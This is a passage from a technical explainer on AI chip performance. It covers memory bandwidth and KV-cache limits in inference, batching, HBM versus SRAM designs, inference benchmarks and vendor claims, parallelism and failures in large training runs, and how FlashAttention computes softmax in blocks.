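Operators reduce this waste by decoding many users' sequences together, so each fetched weight serves all of them. A batch of B sequences performs 4 × B FLOP per byte, which reaches the threshold at roughly 290 sequences. The table counts only the weights and assumes the chip fetches and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time.

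| Sequences in the batch | Fetching weights (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.014 | 246 | 246 |
| 32 | 4.1 | 0.44 | 246 | 7,900 |
| 290 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 246 | 71,000 |
| 600 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 120 | 72,000 |

Up to about 290 sequences, each extra user costs almost nothing. Beyond that, total output stops growing and every user gets a slower answer.

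### Why batching does not help with the KV cache

The weights are not the only data a chip has to fetch during decode. In attention, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The model compares a new token with all the earlier keys to decide how much each earlier value should count. Since earlier keys and values never change, the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recalculating them. The size of the cache in bytes is

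2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads, each 128 numbers wide. In 16 bits, every token therefore adds 327,680 bytes. At a context of 128K (131,072 tokens), Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 42.9 GB, which is more than the 35 GB of 4-bit weights.

The chip has to reread this cache for each new token. On a TPU 8i, this adds 5.0 milliseconds, which raises the time per token from 4.1 to 9.1 milliseconds and cuts the speed from 246 tokens per second to 110.

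The chip fetches the weights once for the whole batch but fetches a separate cache for each user. With five users, a step takes 4.1 + 5 × 5.0 = 29 milliseconds, and each user gets 34 tokens per second. A sixth user's cache would not fit in memory, since the weights and five caches already take up 250 of the chip's 288 GB.

The problem starts with much shorter texts, at about 360 tokens, where reading one user's cache takes as long as that user's share of the arithmetic. Past that length, each added user adds more memory time than arithmetic time, so no batch can keep the TPU 8i's arithmetic units in full use while it decodes with this model. The figure of 290 sequences holds only for very short texts.

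Developers have responded with versions of attention that store less for each token. According to Epoch AI, the cache of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, takes up about 33 kilobytes per token at 8-bit precision, a tenth as much as Llama's.

### How busy a real system is

Epoch AI estimated how much time a GB200 rack would spend on arithmetic and on memory traffic when running Kimi K2.6, with 8,000 tokens in each prompt and 1,000 in each answer. For a batch of B users, prefill and decode together take about 1.5 × B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of memory traffic. Almost all of the 869 milliseconds is spent fetching 500 GB of weights a thousand times, once per output token.

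With 100 users, arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and memory traffic takes 919. Operators can use the idle arithmetic units to run prefill for some requests while others decode, which is called chunked prefill. Arithmetic and memory traffic take equal time at around 870 users per rack, and adding users beyond that does not increase total output.

Speculative decoding is another way to use the idle units. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass, so each fetch of the weights can yield more than one token. Epoch AI estimates the gain at about three times for decode and 1.6 to 2 times for the whole request.

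Epoch AI then compared its predictions with 111 measured runs of a closely related model. In the best fit, the GPUs reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time GPUs spend exchanging data. With these corrections, the estimated output of a rack fell from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The TPU 8i times above assume perfect efficiency, so they are also best cases.

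### Faster memory beside the chip or on it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the standard solution to the memory bottleneck. It sits so close to the processor that thousands of short connections can work in parallel. According to Epoch AI, the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has recently grown 4.1 times a year, faster than their arithmetic capacity, which has grown 3.4 times a year. But HBM is hard to make and has been in short supply since 2025.

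A few companies keep the whole model in SRAM on the processor. Groq's chips, for example, have no HBM. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives their bandwidth as 150 TB/s, compared with 8 TB/s for each GPU in a GB200 rack. At that speed, a chip spends very little time waiting for weights, even with a single user.

SRAM stores far less than DRAM in the same area, because an SRAM cell normally takes six transistors, whereas a DRAM cell takes one transistor and a capacitor. A Groq chip holds less than a gigabyte, so operators have to spread a 35 GB model across at least dozens of chips. Cerebras instead makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer. According to Caballo Compute's *InferBench*, this chip holds 44 GB, too little for the 140 GB that a 70-billion-weight model takes up in 16 bits. In 4 bits the model would fit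 and leave 9 GB, enough for about 27,000 tokens of Llama's 16-bit cache, shared among all users.

SRAM designs are therefore best for answering a few users quickly, while HBM is better for large batches and long texts. Nvidia now offers both. After hiring much of Groq's staff, it presented a rack of Groq chips in August 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Nvidia says the rack is already in production.

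### Separate chips for training and inference

Training processes huge numbers of tokens at once, so its arithmetic intensity is high and bandwidth matters less. Google designed the TPU 8t and 8i around this difference:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 speed (petaFLOP/s) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| On-chip SRAM (MB) | 128 | 384 |
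| FLOP per byte needed to stay busy | 1,930 | 1,170 |

The 8i gives up a fifth of the arithmetic speed for a third more bandwidth and capacity. The extra bandwidth cuts the minimum time per token for the 70-billion-weight model from 5.4 milliseconds to 4.1. The change is moderate, and Gupta and Mugazambi say either chip can do both jobs. The split also means Google has to design two chips and predict how many of each it will need.

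Google also put 384 MB of SRAM on the 8i, three times as much as on the previous TPU, so that more of the KV cache can stay on the chip. But that holds only about 1,200 tokens of Llama 3 70B's 16-bit cache, or about 12,000 tokens of Kimi K2.6's. Long texts still need HBM unless many chips share the cache.

Google says the 8i offers up to 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood, the previous TPU. InferenceX, the public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, lists Ironwood but not yet the 8i, so there is no independent check of Google's figure.

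### Arithmetic inside the memory

Processing in memory avoids much of the traffic between memory and the processor by putting simple arithmetic units inside the DRAM chips. Near-memory designs put the units just outside the storage cells, for example in the bottom layer of an HBM stack.

Computing inside the memory suits attention during decode well. In Llama 3 70B, eight of the new token's query heads use the same stored key, so a GPU fetches the key's 128 numbers to calculate only eight scores. Processing units in the memory could calculate these scores and send out only the results, which would cut this traffic by a factor of 16. Prefill would benefit much less because it already reuses each fetched number many times.

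Logic built into memory chips is slower than a processor's because DRAM factories optimise for dense storage. Every arithmetic unit also takes up space that could have stored data, and software has to place each number where the right unit can reach it. Patel and Singh consider processing in memory the most promising near-term response to the memory problem, but as an addition to GPUs rather than a replacement. None of the accelerators listed in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* uses processing in memory.

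### Using slower memory for long sessions

AI agents work through a task in many steps, and a larger memory can help them even if it is slow. At each step, the software sends the model the whole session so far, most of which has not changed. The chip only has to process the new part if the KV cache is still in memory, but it must repeat the prefill if the cache was removed to make room for another user. SemiAnalysis explains that long sessions fill up HBM, so operators move caches to ordinary DRAM or flash drives and bring them back when needed.

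WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested shared flash storage on a server with eight GPUs and 512 active coding sessions. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that with HBM alone, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier work. Adding the flash storage raised output per GPU-hour by a factor of 3.7 and increased the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells storage systems, so it has an interest in this result, but the gain is plausible because so much of the original work was repetition.

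### Measuring inference capacity

Peak FLOP/s does not capture memory or communication between chips, so in November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also takes these into account. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the index, which estimates how much of a fixed set of agentic tasks each chip could handle relative to one GB300.

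According to Nexithon Technologies, the index rates a GB300 at roughly 25 times an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, although the GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. Bandwidth per chip rose by only about 2.4 times, so it does not explain the difference either.

Capacity probably explains much of it. Eight H100s, the usual number in a server, have 640 GB of memory in total. A trillion-weight model in 4 bits takes up 500 GB, which leaves 17.5 GB per GPU for KV caches. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB, so the same model leaves about 280 GB per GPU, or 16 times as much. The rack can therefore run far more sessions at once, and they all share each fetch of the weights.

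The links between chips matter too. The index rates a GPU in a 72-GPU rack at about 1.9 times the capacity of the same type in an eight-GPU server. Measured differences can be larger. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a B200, an earlier Blackwell GPU, produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack.

Epoch AI then combined the index with data on chip sales. Li (2026) reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The new chips improved much more on the index than in FLOP/s, so adding them raised agentic inference capacity faster. For example, if a company with 100 H100s buys 10 GB300s, its 8-bit compute grows by 25%, but its capacity on the index grows to 3.5 times what it was.

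The figure of 4.6 depends on the tasks Epoch AI chose. The new racks have a larger advantage on long agentic sessions, which need a lot of memory, than on short chats. In its May estimate for Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI had projected growth of 3.4 times a year.

### Checking vendors' claims

Nvidia advertises that GB300 racks deliver up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as its previous generation, Hopper, and cost as little as 1/35 as much per token. Two independent benchmarks help check such claims.

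InferenceX runs public test scripts on real hardware and publishes the logs. Its agentic test, AgentX, replays 393 recorded coding sessions, keeping their lengths and timing but replacing the text. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* reports a median request of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, so the test puts heavy demands on the KV cache. Nvidia, AMD and Google all support InferenceX, but anyone with the same hardware can rerun its tests. The other benchmark, AA-AgentPerf from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how many agents a system can support per megawatt at a set speed.

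Two benchmarks confirm that the GB300 is much faster than Hopper chips such as the H100. SemiAnalysis measured up to 100 times the H100's output when the GB300 ran in FP4 and the H100 in FP8, and up to 65 times when both ran in FP8. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that the GB300 was 20 times as fast as Hopper on AA-AgentPerf. But a summary of the InferenceX results on the forum SemiWiki puts the gain per dollar at 9.7 to 65 times, depending on how fast each user's answer must be generated.

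The TPU 8i has only 1.3 times the bandwidth of the TPU 8t, but its advantage in the number of users it can serve grows with the speed each user requires. Suppose each chip runs the 70-billion-weight model at its full bandwidth, and each user has a context of 4,096 tokens, with a 16-bit cache of 1.3 GB. At 50 tokens per second per user, the 8i can serve 102 users and the 8t can serve 71, a ratio of 1.4. At 175 tokens per second, the 8t spends nearly all its time fetching weights and can serve just one user, while the 8i can serve ten. At 200 tokens per second, the 8t cannot serve anyone.

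This is a reason for caution about Nvidia's claim that its newest rack, Vera Rubin, achieves up to 30 times the output per megawatt of GB300. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) explains that Nvidia made the measurement itself, and Nvidia gives the speed as 160 tokens per second per user. In results that the industry group MLCommons published in November, a Vera Rubin system reached 161 tokens per second per user while handling only five requests at a time. Nexithon Technologies notes that with 1,536 requests, total output was 61 times higher, but each user got only 32 tokens per second and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. These results do not compare Vera Rubin with GB300, so they neither confirm nor refute the factor of 30.

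Model size can change a ratio just as much. On AgentX, Nvidia compared GB300 with a server of eight H200s, which are Hopper chips with more memory than the H100. GB300 produced up to 15 times as much output per megawatt for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, and up to 80 times as much for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Memory capacity is a likely reason. Eight H200s have 1.13 TB of memory. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek's weights take up 0.8 TB, while Kimi K3's take up 1.4 TB and do not fit.

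Nvidia's own comparisons also leave out its competitors. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, found that Amazon's Trainium3 gave better performance for its total cost than every accelerator on AgentX except Vera Rubin, at every speed tested. They attribute this partly to Amazon's low costs and partly to the chip's design. For example, Trainium3 can reach its full HBM bandwidth even with small transfers, whereas Nvidia's GPUs cannot. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) puts Trainium3's advantage in performance per dollar at up to 2.28 times, but adds that the GB300 produced its first token sooner.

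Software alone can also reverse such rankings. Between February and May 2026, AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second on the same model, and Wing VC credits the gain to three changes to an open-source program for running models.

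## Linking many chips into one machine

One chip has far too little memory to train a frontier model, even if that memory is fast enough. The usual training method, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, counts 10 bytes per weight, 2 for the weight and 4 for each average. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 700 GB, while a TPU 8t has 216 GB.

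Time is an even bigger obstacle. Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A TPU v5p, Google's 2023 training chip, peaks at 459 trillion FLOP/s in BF16. At half that speed, one chip would need about 870 years to train the model. About 18,800 chips could do it in 17 days if they never had to wait for each other.

Engineers divide the work in four ways, and large training runs usually combine several of them:

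| Parallelism | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole model and a share of the training examples | Gradients | Once per training step |
| Tensor | A slice of every weight matrix | The numbers passing between layers | Before and after each layer |
| Pipeline | A few whole layers | The numbers leaving its last layer | Once per small batch, forwards and backwards |
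| Expert | A few of the model's experts | Individual tokens | Twice per expert layer, forwards and backwards |

### Data parallelism and the ring all-reduce

In data parallelism, each chip has its own copy of the model and computes gradients from its own examples. The chips must add their gradients together before updating the weights, or their copies would diverge. They can do this with an all-reduce, which gives every chip the total. An all-reduce is a collective operation, meaning an exchange in which many chips take part at once.

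The chips can do this in a ring. In the example below, three chips have three gradients each. At every step, each chip sends one number to the next chip, and chip 3 sends to chip 1. In the first two steps the receiver adds the number to its own, and in the last two it copies a finished total, shown in bold.

| Step | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 100, 200, 300 |
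| 1 | 1, 2, 303 | 11, 20, 30 | 100, 220, 300 |
| 2 | 1, **222**, 303 | 11, 20, **333** | **111**, 220, 300 |
| 3 | **111**, **222**, 303 | 11, **222**, **333** | **111**, 220, **333** |
| 4 | **111**, **222**, **333** | **111**, **222**, **333** | **111**, **222**, **333** |

With N chips there are 2(N − 1) steps, and each chip sends 1/N of its data per step. The total time is therefore about

2 × (N − 1)/N × bytes ÷ bandwidth

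The 16-bit gradients of a 70-billion-weight model take up 140 GB. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports about 45 GB/s per GPU in rings of 16 across Meta's network. At that speed, the all-reduce takes 2 × 15/16 × 140/45 = 5.8 seconds. A ring of 1,024 GPUs at the same speed would take only 6.2 seconds, because the time for a ring of N GPUs is proportional to (N − 1)/N, which never exceeds 1.

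Chips can hide much of this time by communicating while they calculate. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so the chips can add up that layer's gradients while they work on the layer before it. If 1,024 GPUs share a batch of 16 million tokens and each runs at 450 trillion FLOP/s, the backward pass takes 9.7 seconds, long enough to hide nearly all of the 6.2-second all-reduce. With ten times as many GPUs and the same batch, the backward pass takes only 1 second, and the GPUs spend most of the step waiting for gradients.

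The number of tokens per chip determines whether arithmetic or communication takes longer. The backward pass takes 4 FLOP per weight for each token, and the all-reduce sends about 4 bytes per weight. Arithmetic therefore takes longer only if each chip has more tokens than its FLOP/s divided by its bandwidth. *How To Scale Your Model* puts this threshold at 2,550 tokens for a TPU v5p using two of its six links, and 850 using all six. At 850 tokens per chip, a batch of 40 million tokens could keep about 47,000 chips busy. Researchers cannot keep enlarging the batch to use more chips, because beyond a certain size extra examples barely improve the gradient.

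Ordinary data parallelism also requires the whole model to fit on each chip, which limits a 96 GB TPU v5p to about 9 billion weights. Fully sharded data parallelism avoids this by storing only a slice of the weights and running averages on each chip. Each chip collects a layer's full weights from the other chips just before using them, then discards them. This adds traffic to the forward pass, but the chips can fetch the next layer's weights while they work on the current one.

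### Tensor and pipeline parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across chips. In the small layer from the first section, one chip could hold the weights 2 and 1 and calculate the first output, 16, while another holds 3 and 4 and calculates the second, 39. The next layer needs both outputs, so neither chip can continue until they have exchanged them.

That makes the exchange hard to overlap with arithmetic. Using more chips also reduces each chip's arithmetic without reducing the data it has to receive. On a TPU v5p, communication takes longer than arithmetic beyond 8 to 16 chips for most models. Within that limit, tensor parallelism works well alongside full sharding. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that together they keep a TPU v5p busy with about 100 tokens per chip instead of 850.

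Pipeline parallelism gives each chip several consecutive layers, so a model with 80 layers could run on 8 chips with 10 layers each. Little data crosses between chips, so this method suits slower links. But the second chip has nothing to do until the first one finishes. Engineers shorten the wait by cutting the batch into small pieces and sending them through one after another. With p chips and m pieces, each chip is idle for a fraction (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. For 8 chips, this is 88% with a single piece and 18% with 32.

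Engineers generally reserve the fastest links for the exchanges that are hardest to overlap with computation. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement at Meta, where tensor parallelism stays on the fastest links, expert and pipeline parallelism come next, and data parallelism covers the longest distances. The delay for a message is 7 times as long between racks as within one, 15 times as long between zones of a data centre and 30 times as long between buildings.

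### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the large layers in a transformer with many smaller networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and selects a few. The model can therefore have many more weights without doing more arithmetic per token. According to Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. The chips still need memory for all 685 billion, so engineers usually put different experts on different chips.

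Any token may need any expert, so every chip has to send tokens to every other chip. This is an all-to-all, and a second one returns the results. In each exchange, a chip sends

tokens × experts per token × numbers per token × (E − 1)/E

numbers, where E is the number of chips that share the experts.

DeepSeek-V3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers and sends it to 8 experts. If the experts are spread across 64 chips and each chip holds 4,096 tokens in 16-bit format, each chip sends 462 MB. At 100 GB/s, the speed of a current network card, this takes 4.6 milliseconds, and returning the results takes another 4.6. The layer's arithmetic takes about 5 milliseconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the chips would spend longer communicating than calculating. Links ten times as fast would cut the two exchanges to 0.9 milliseconds in total.

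Real systems have the same problem. Nvidia's engineers found that all-to-all traffic can take up to 60% of training time when experts are spread across several servers and nobody has optimised the exchange. *Piper* (2026) tested 2 to 64 GPUs and found that bandwidth dropped sharply as soon as traffic left a single server.

Mixture-of-experts models also use the arithmetic units less efficiently. Small experts use small matrices, and the router may overload some chips while others sit idle. Nvidia's engineers found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time of Llama 3 405B, which has no experts, but less than half for DeepSeek-V3. The design can still be well worth using because it saves so much arithmetic, but the time saved depends heavily on the network.

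### Why Google uses two network layouts

Google connects its TPU 8t training chips in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip links to six neighbours and the last chip in every row connects back to the first. A message therefore needs to travel at most halfway around a row in each dimension. For 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 grid, Gupta and Mugazambi calculate a longest path of 8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops.

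The TPU 8i inference chips use a layout called Boardfly. Four chips form a board, and eight boards form a group in which every board has a direct link to every other. Optical links connect each group directly to all the others. With 1,024 chips, the longest path between any two is only 7 hops. Google says the layout cuts delays by up to 50% in work that requires a lot of communication between chips.

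Google kept the torus for training because a ring all-reduce sends data only between neighbours. Every message travels one hop, so the length of the longest path makes no difference. Chips also exchange large amounts of data during training, but they can do this while they calculate, so bandwidth matters more than delay. Delay matters more in inference because chips must complete many small exchanges before they can produce the next token. A torus is also easier to extend, since each TPU contains its own router. A TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips, while a Boardfly pod has at most 1,152.

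The torus is less suitable for training mixture-of-experts models. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the bandwidth between the two halves of a 9,216-chip Ironwood pod as 76,800 GB/s. If every chip sent tokens evenly to all the others, each could send only about 33 GB/s, although its six links can carry 600 GB/s. In a block of 64 chips, each could send 200 GB/s by the same calculation. Engineers can therefore avoid most of the problem by keeping a layer's experts within a small block.

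### Nvidia's racks and Google's pods

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs with NVLink, the company's own high-speed link. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), which presents a faster program for mixture-of-experts layers, describes the GPUs as fully interconnected. Switch chips let each GPU send data to any other in the rack without passing it through a third GPU, which makes the rack well suited to all-to-all traffic.

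Beyond the rack, GPUs communicate over a data-centre network with roughly a tenth of the bandwidth, so software for more than 72 GPUs has to handle two very different speeds. A TPU pod has longer paths, but it connects thousands of chips with one kind of link. Jouppi and colleagues, who work for Google, argue that this makes programming simpler, though they do not test the two designs on the same model. They add that without Google's optical switches, each rack would need spare TPUs and separate switches, which could take up nearly half its space. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists a larger Nvidia system, NVL576, for 2027, so the difference in size between Nvidia's systems and TPU pods may shrink.

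Linking more chips accounts for a large part of the growth in TPU performance. The peak speed of a pod rose 3,600-fold between 2017 and 2025. Pods had 36 times as many chips, each chip was 50 times as fast in BF16, and switching to FP8 doubled the speed. The power rating of a pod rose 123-fold, so performance per watt rose 29-fold.

OpenAI and Microsoft redesigned the network outside the rack. Their standard switch can connect 64 cables at 800 gigabits per second or 512 at 100. In *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026) explain that three layers of switches connect only 65,536 GPUs at the higher speed. Splitting each GPU's connection across eight parallel networks of 100-gigabit links allows two layers to connect 131,072. This design also needs a third fewer optical parts and two-fifths fewer switches.

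The slower cables congest easily if a transfer has to stay on one path, and in synchronous training, where all chips work in step, the slowest transfer holds up all of them. The companies, together with AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia, therefore developed a protocol called MRC that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and stops using any that fail. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) presents the 131,000-GPU figure as the design's capacity, but MRC is already in use on OpenAI's largest GB200 systems.

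### Failures in large runs

Each additional chip is another part that can break, and in synchronous training one broken part can stop the whole run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faulty GPUs alone interrupted the training of Meta's 405-billion-weight model 148 times in 54 days. In a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day. The most common cause was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), at 23%.

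Some faults produce wrong numbers without stopping the chip. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, estimates that such silent corruption would affect training every week or two. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days.

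Google's optical switches let a job use working hardware elsewhere in the pod when some hardware fails. A job on 2,048 TPUs depends on 512 host computers. If each host works 99.9% of the time, all 512 work at once only 60% of the time. If each works 99% of the time, that figure falls below 1%. The switches can connect any 32 working blocks of 64 chips to form the job's torus. An Ironwood pod has 144 blocks, so it can run four such jobs and keep 16 blocks spare. *TPU v4* (2023) reports that with the switches, most job sizes still run reasonably well at 99% host reliability.

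MRC handles network failures. OpenAI reports that several links per minute briefly dropped out during training without measurably slowing the job. Its engineers also restarted four switches during one frontier run without having to coordinate with the training team.

### Measured efficiency

Large runs can make progress nearly all the time despite these failures:

- Google raised the share of useful time in its largest first-generation Gemini run from 85% to 97%.
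- Meta achieved 95% to 97% with about 32,000 GPUs.
- Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in multiple data centres. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing.

The system that trained Gemini 2.5 could drop a failed group of chips and continue at about 97% of full speed. Each interruption delayed the job by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more if training had to wait for replacements.

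These percentages measure time, not how much of the chips' peak speed the run used. The largest run with a published speed is Meta's test on 98,304 H100s in four buildings, where each GPU averaged about 450 trillion FLOP/s, or about 45% of an H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. The test was short and Meta ran it only once, so it does not show how efficient months of training would be.

Salpekar and colleagues used the test to estimate how much training time would be lost to failures at that size. They assume a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart, so ordinary synchronous training would make progress only 44% of the time. Meta's new method divides the GPUs into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model, and lets 11 continue while the twelfth recovers. If all the groups stop for only three minutes per failure, training would make progress 80% of the time.

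Both percentages are calculated and depend heavily on the assumptions. In the test, the groups stopped for about three minutes when one failed and another 100 seconds when it rejoined, which would give about 72%. Meta later fixed two causes of delay without repeating the test. But the assumed failure rate is high. At the rate from the 32,000-GPU job, with eight GPUs per server, a failure would occur only every 51 minutes, and ordinary training would make progress about 80% of the time even with 10-minute restarts.

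### Google's figures for larger clusters

Gupta and Mugazambi say that Google's new Virgo network can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips in a single fabric, and that Google's software can scale to more than a million chips in one training cluster. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, add that the 134,000 chips would be in one data centre and the million spread over several sites. The same network can connect up to 80,000 GPUs in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks at one site, and up to 960,000 across several.

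Google promises "near-linear" scaling but has not published results from a training run at either size. Its figure of more than 1,700 exaFLOP/s for the single fabric is just the peak FP4 speed of one chip multiplied by 134,000.

The fabric is also much slower than the links inside a pod. Its total of 47 petabits per second is about 44 GB/s per chip, while the links within a TPU 8t pod carry about 1,200 GB/s per chip, twice Ironwood's bandwidth. A job on 134,000 chips would therefore still need to keep most of its traffic inside the pods.

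### Training across distant sites

Data parallelism is usually the best choice between sites because its exchanges are infrequent and easy to overlap with computation. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that a TPU v5p pod can keep its chips busy across an ordinary data-centre network if it has at least 71,000 tokens per step. Large runs easily exceed this because they split batches of millions of tokens among a few pods. Fully synchronous training across several data centres has already worked for Gemini 2.5.

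When the links are slower, sites can exchange updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Suppose two sites train a 70-billion-weight model and each step takes 20 seconds. Sending 140 GB of updates at every step requires 7 GB/s, but sending them every 100 steps requires an average of 0.07 GB/s. The copies diverge between exchanges, which could make the final model worse.

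Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) goes further and lets sites continue without waiting for one that has failed or fallen behind. Its models performed about as well as those from ordinary data-parallel training. In simulations of failures in a much larger system of 2.4 million chips, ordinary training that can drop failed chips did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% when the system was split into 16 independent groups.

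The experiments used only thousands of real chips, so the results for millions of chips come from the simulation. The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, about nine times the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. At Meta's rate, ordinary training would lose much less time, and the advantage of splitting the system would be smaller.

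## Designing models and software to fit the chip

Even with fast memory and a good network, a program uses only part of a chip's peak arithmetic speed. Engineers call this fraction utilisation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek reached 43.7% when training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs. Meta reached about 45% in a test on 98,304 GPUs.

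These percentages depend on which calculations engineers count. In a language model, each token attends only to earlier tokens, so half of the comparisons in attention are unnecessary. DeepSeek's figure is 43.7% if engineers count all the comparisons and 38.9% if they leave out the unnecessary half.

Utilisation also varies within a model. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports tests of a leading attention program on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU with a BF16 peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. On texts of 1,024 tokens, the program reached 61% of the peak on the forward pass and 37% on the backward pass. Developers can recover some of the lost speed by rewriting the software, and some only by changing the model.

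### What kernels and compilers do

A GPU runs a model as a series of kernels, small programs that each perform one step. A typical kernel loads its inputs from HBM, does the arithmetic and writes the result back. The compiler turns the researcher's code into kernels for a particular chip.

Compilers save a lot of time by fusing kernels. Suppose a layer has a billion 16-bit outputs, which take up 2 GB. The model adds a constant to each output and then sets negative values to zero. Two separate kernels would each read and write all the outputs, moving 8 GB in total. A fused kernel does both steps while the numbers are on the chip, so it moves only 4 GB. Fusion saves less in training, because the kernel often has to store the intermediate values for the backward pass.

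Compilers handle simple steps like these well, but the most demanding kernels still need specialists. According to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used AI framework, users can do little when a compiler produces a slow kernel, because the compiler hides the details they would need to change. New chips can also make old kernels useless. Blackwell dropped Hopper's matrix instructions, so the best attention kernel for Hopper does not run on it. *MpFA* (2026) notes that even within one generation, kernels written for Nvidia's consumer Blackwell chips cannot fully exploit the data-centre ones.

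A model's dimensions affect its speed on Nvidia's B200 GPU, as they do on a TPU. The Stanford group Hazy Research (2025) found that the B200's tensor cores reach full speed only if the sides of the output matrix are multiples of 128.

### How FlashAttention avoids memory traffic

Attention was hard to fuse. Besides its key and value, each token has a third list of numbers, the query. The model compares each token's query with every key to get scores, which the softmax function turns into weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of the values. For N tokens, the scores form an N-by-N matrix.

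The standard method writes this matrix to HBM, reads it back for the softmax, then writes the resulting weights and reads them back. For a batch of 64 texts of 1,024 tokens and a layer with 16 heads, the matrix has more than a billion entries, or 2.1 GB in 16 bits. These two writes and two reads move 8.6 GB in total.

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, found a way to get the same result without ever writing the matrix to HBM:

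1. Load a block of keys and values into the on-chip SRAM.
2. Load a block of queries and calculate their scores against those keys, which gives one tile of the matrix.
3. Use the tile to update a few running totals for each query, then discard it.
4. Repeat until every query has met every key.

Softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, but the chip never has them all at once. Software also has to subtract the largest score from every score before taking exponentials, because e⁸⁹ is too large for FP32. FlashAttention therefore keeps the largest score so far and corrects the earlier totals whenever a larger one appears.

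Suppose one query has the scores 1, 2, 3 and 1, and the matching values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. To keep the numbers simple, the example uses powers of 2 instead of e, so each score s gets the weight 2^(s − m), where m is the largest score so far.

| Block | Scores | Largest so far | Running sum | Running weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (values 10, 20) | 1, 2 | 2 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.5×10 + 1×20 = 25 |
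| 2 (values 30, 40) | 3, 1 | 3 | 1.5×0.5 + 1 + 0.25 = 2 | 25×0.5 + 1×30 + 0.25×40 = 52.5 |

The largest score rises by 1 in the second block, so the earlier totals shrink by half. The output is 52.5 / 2 = 26.25, exactly what softmax gives with all four scores at once.

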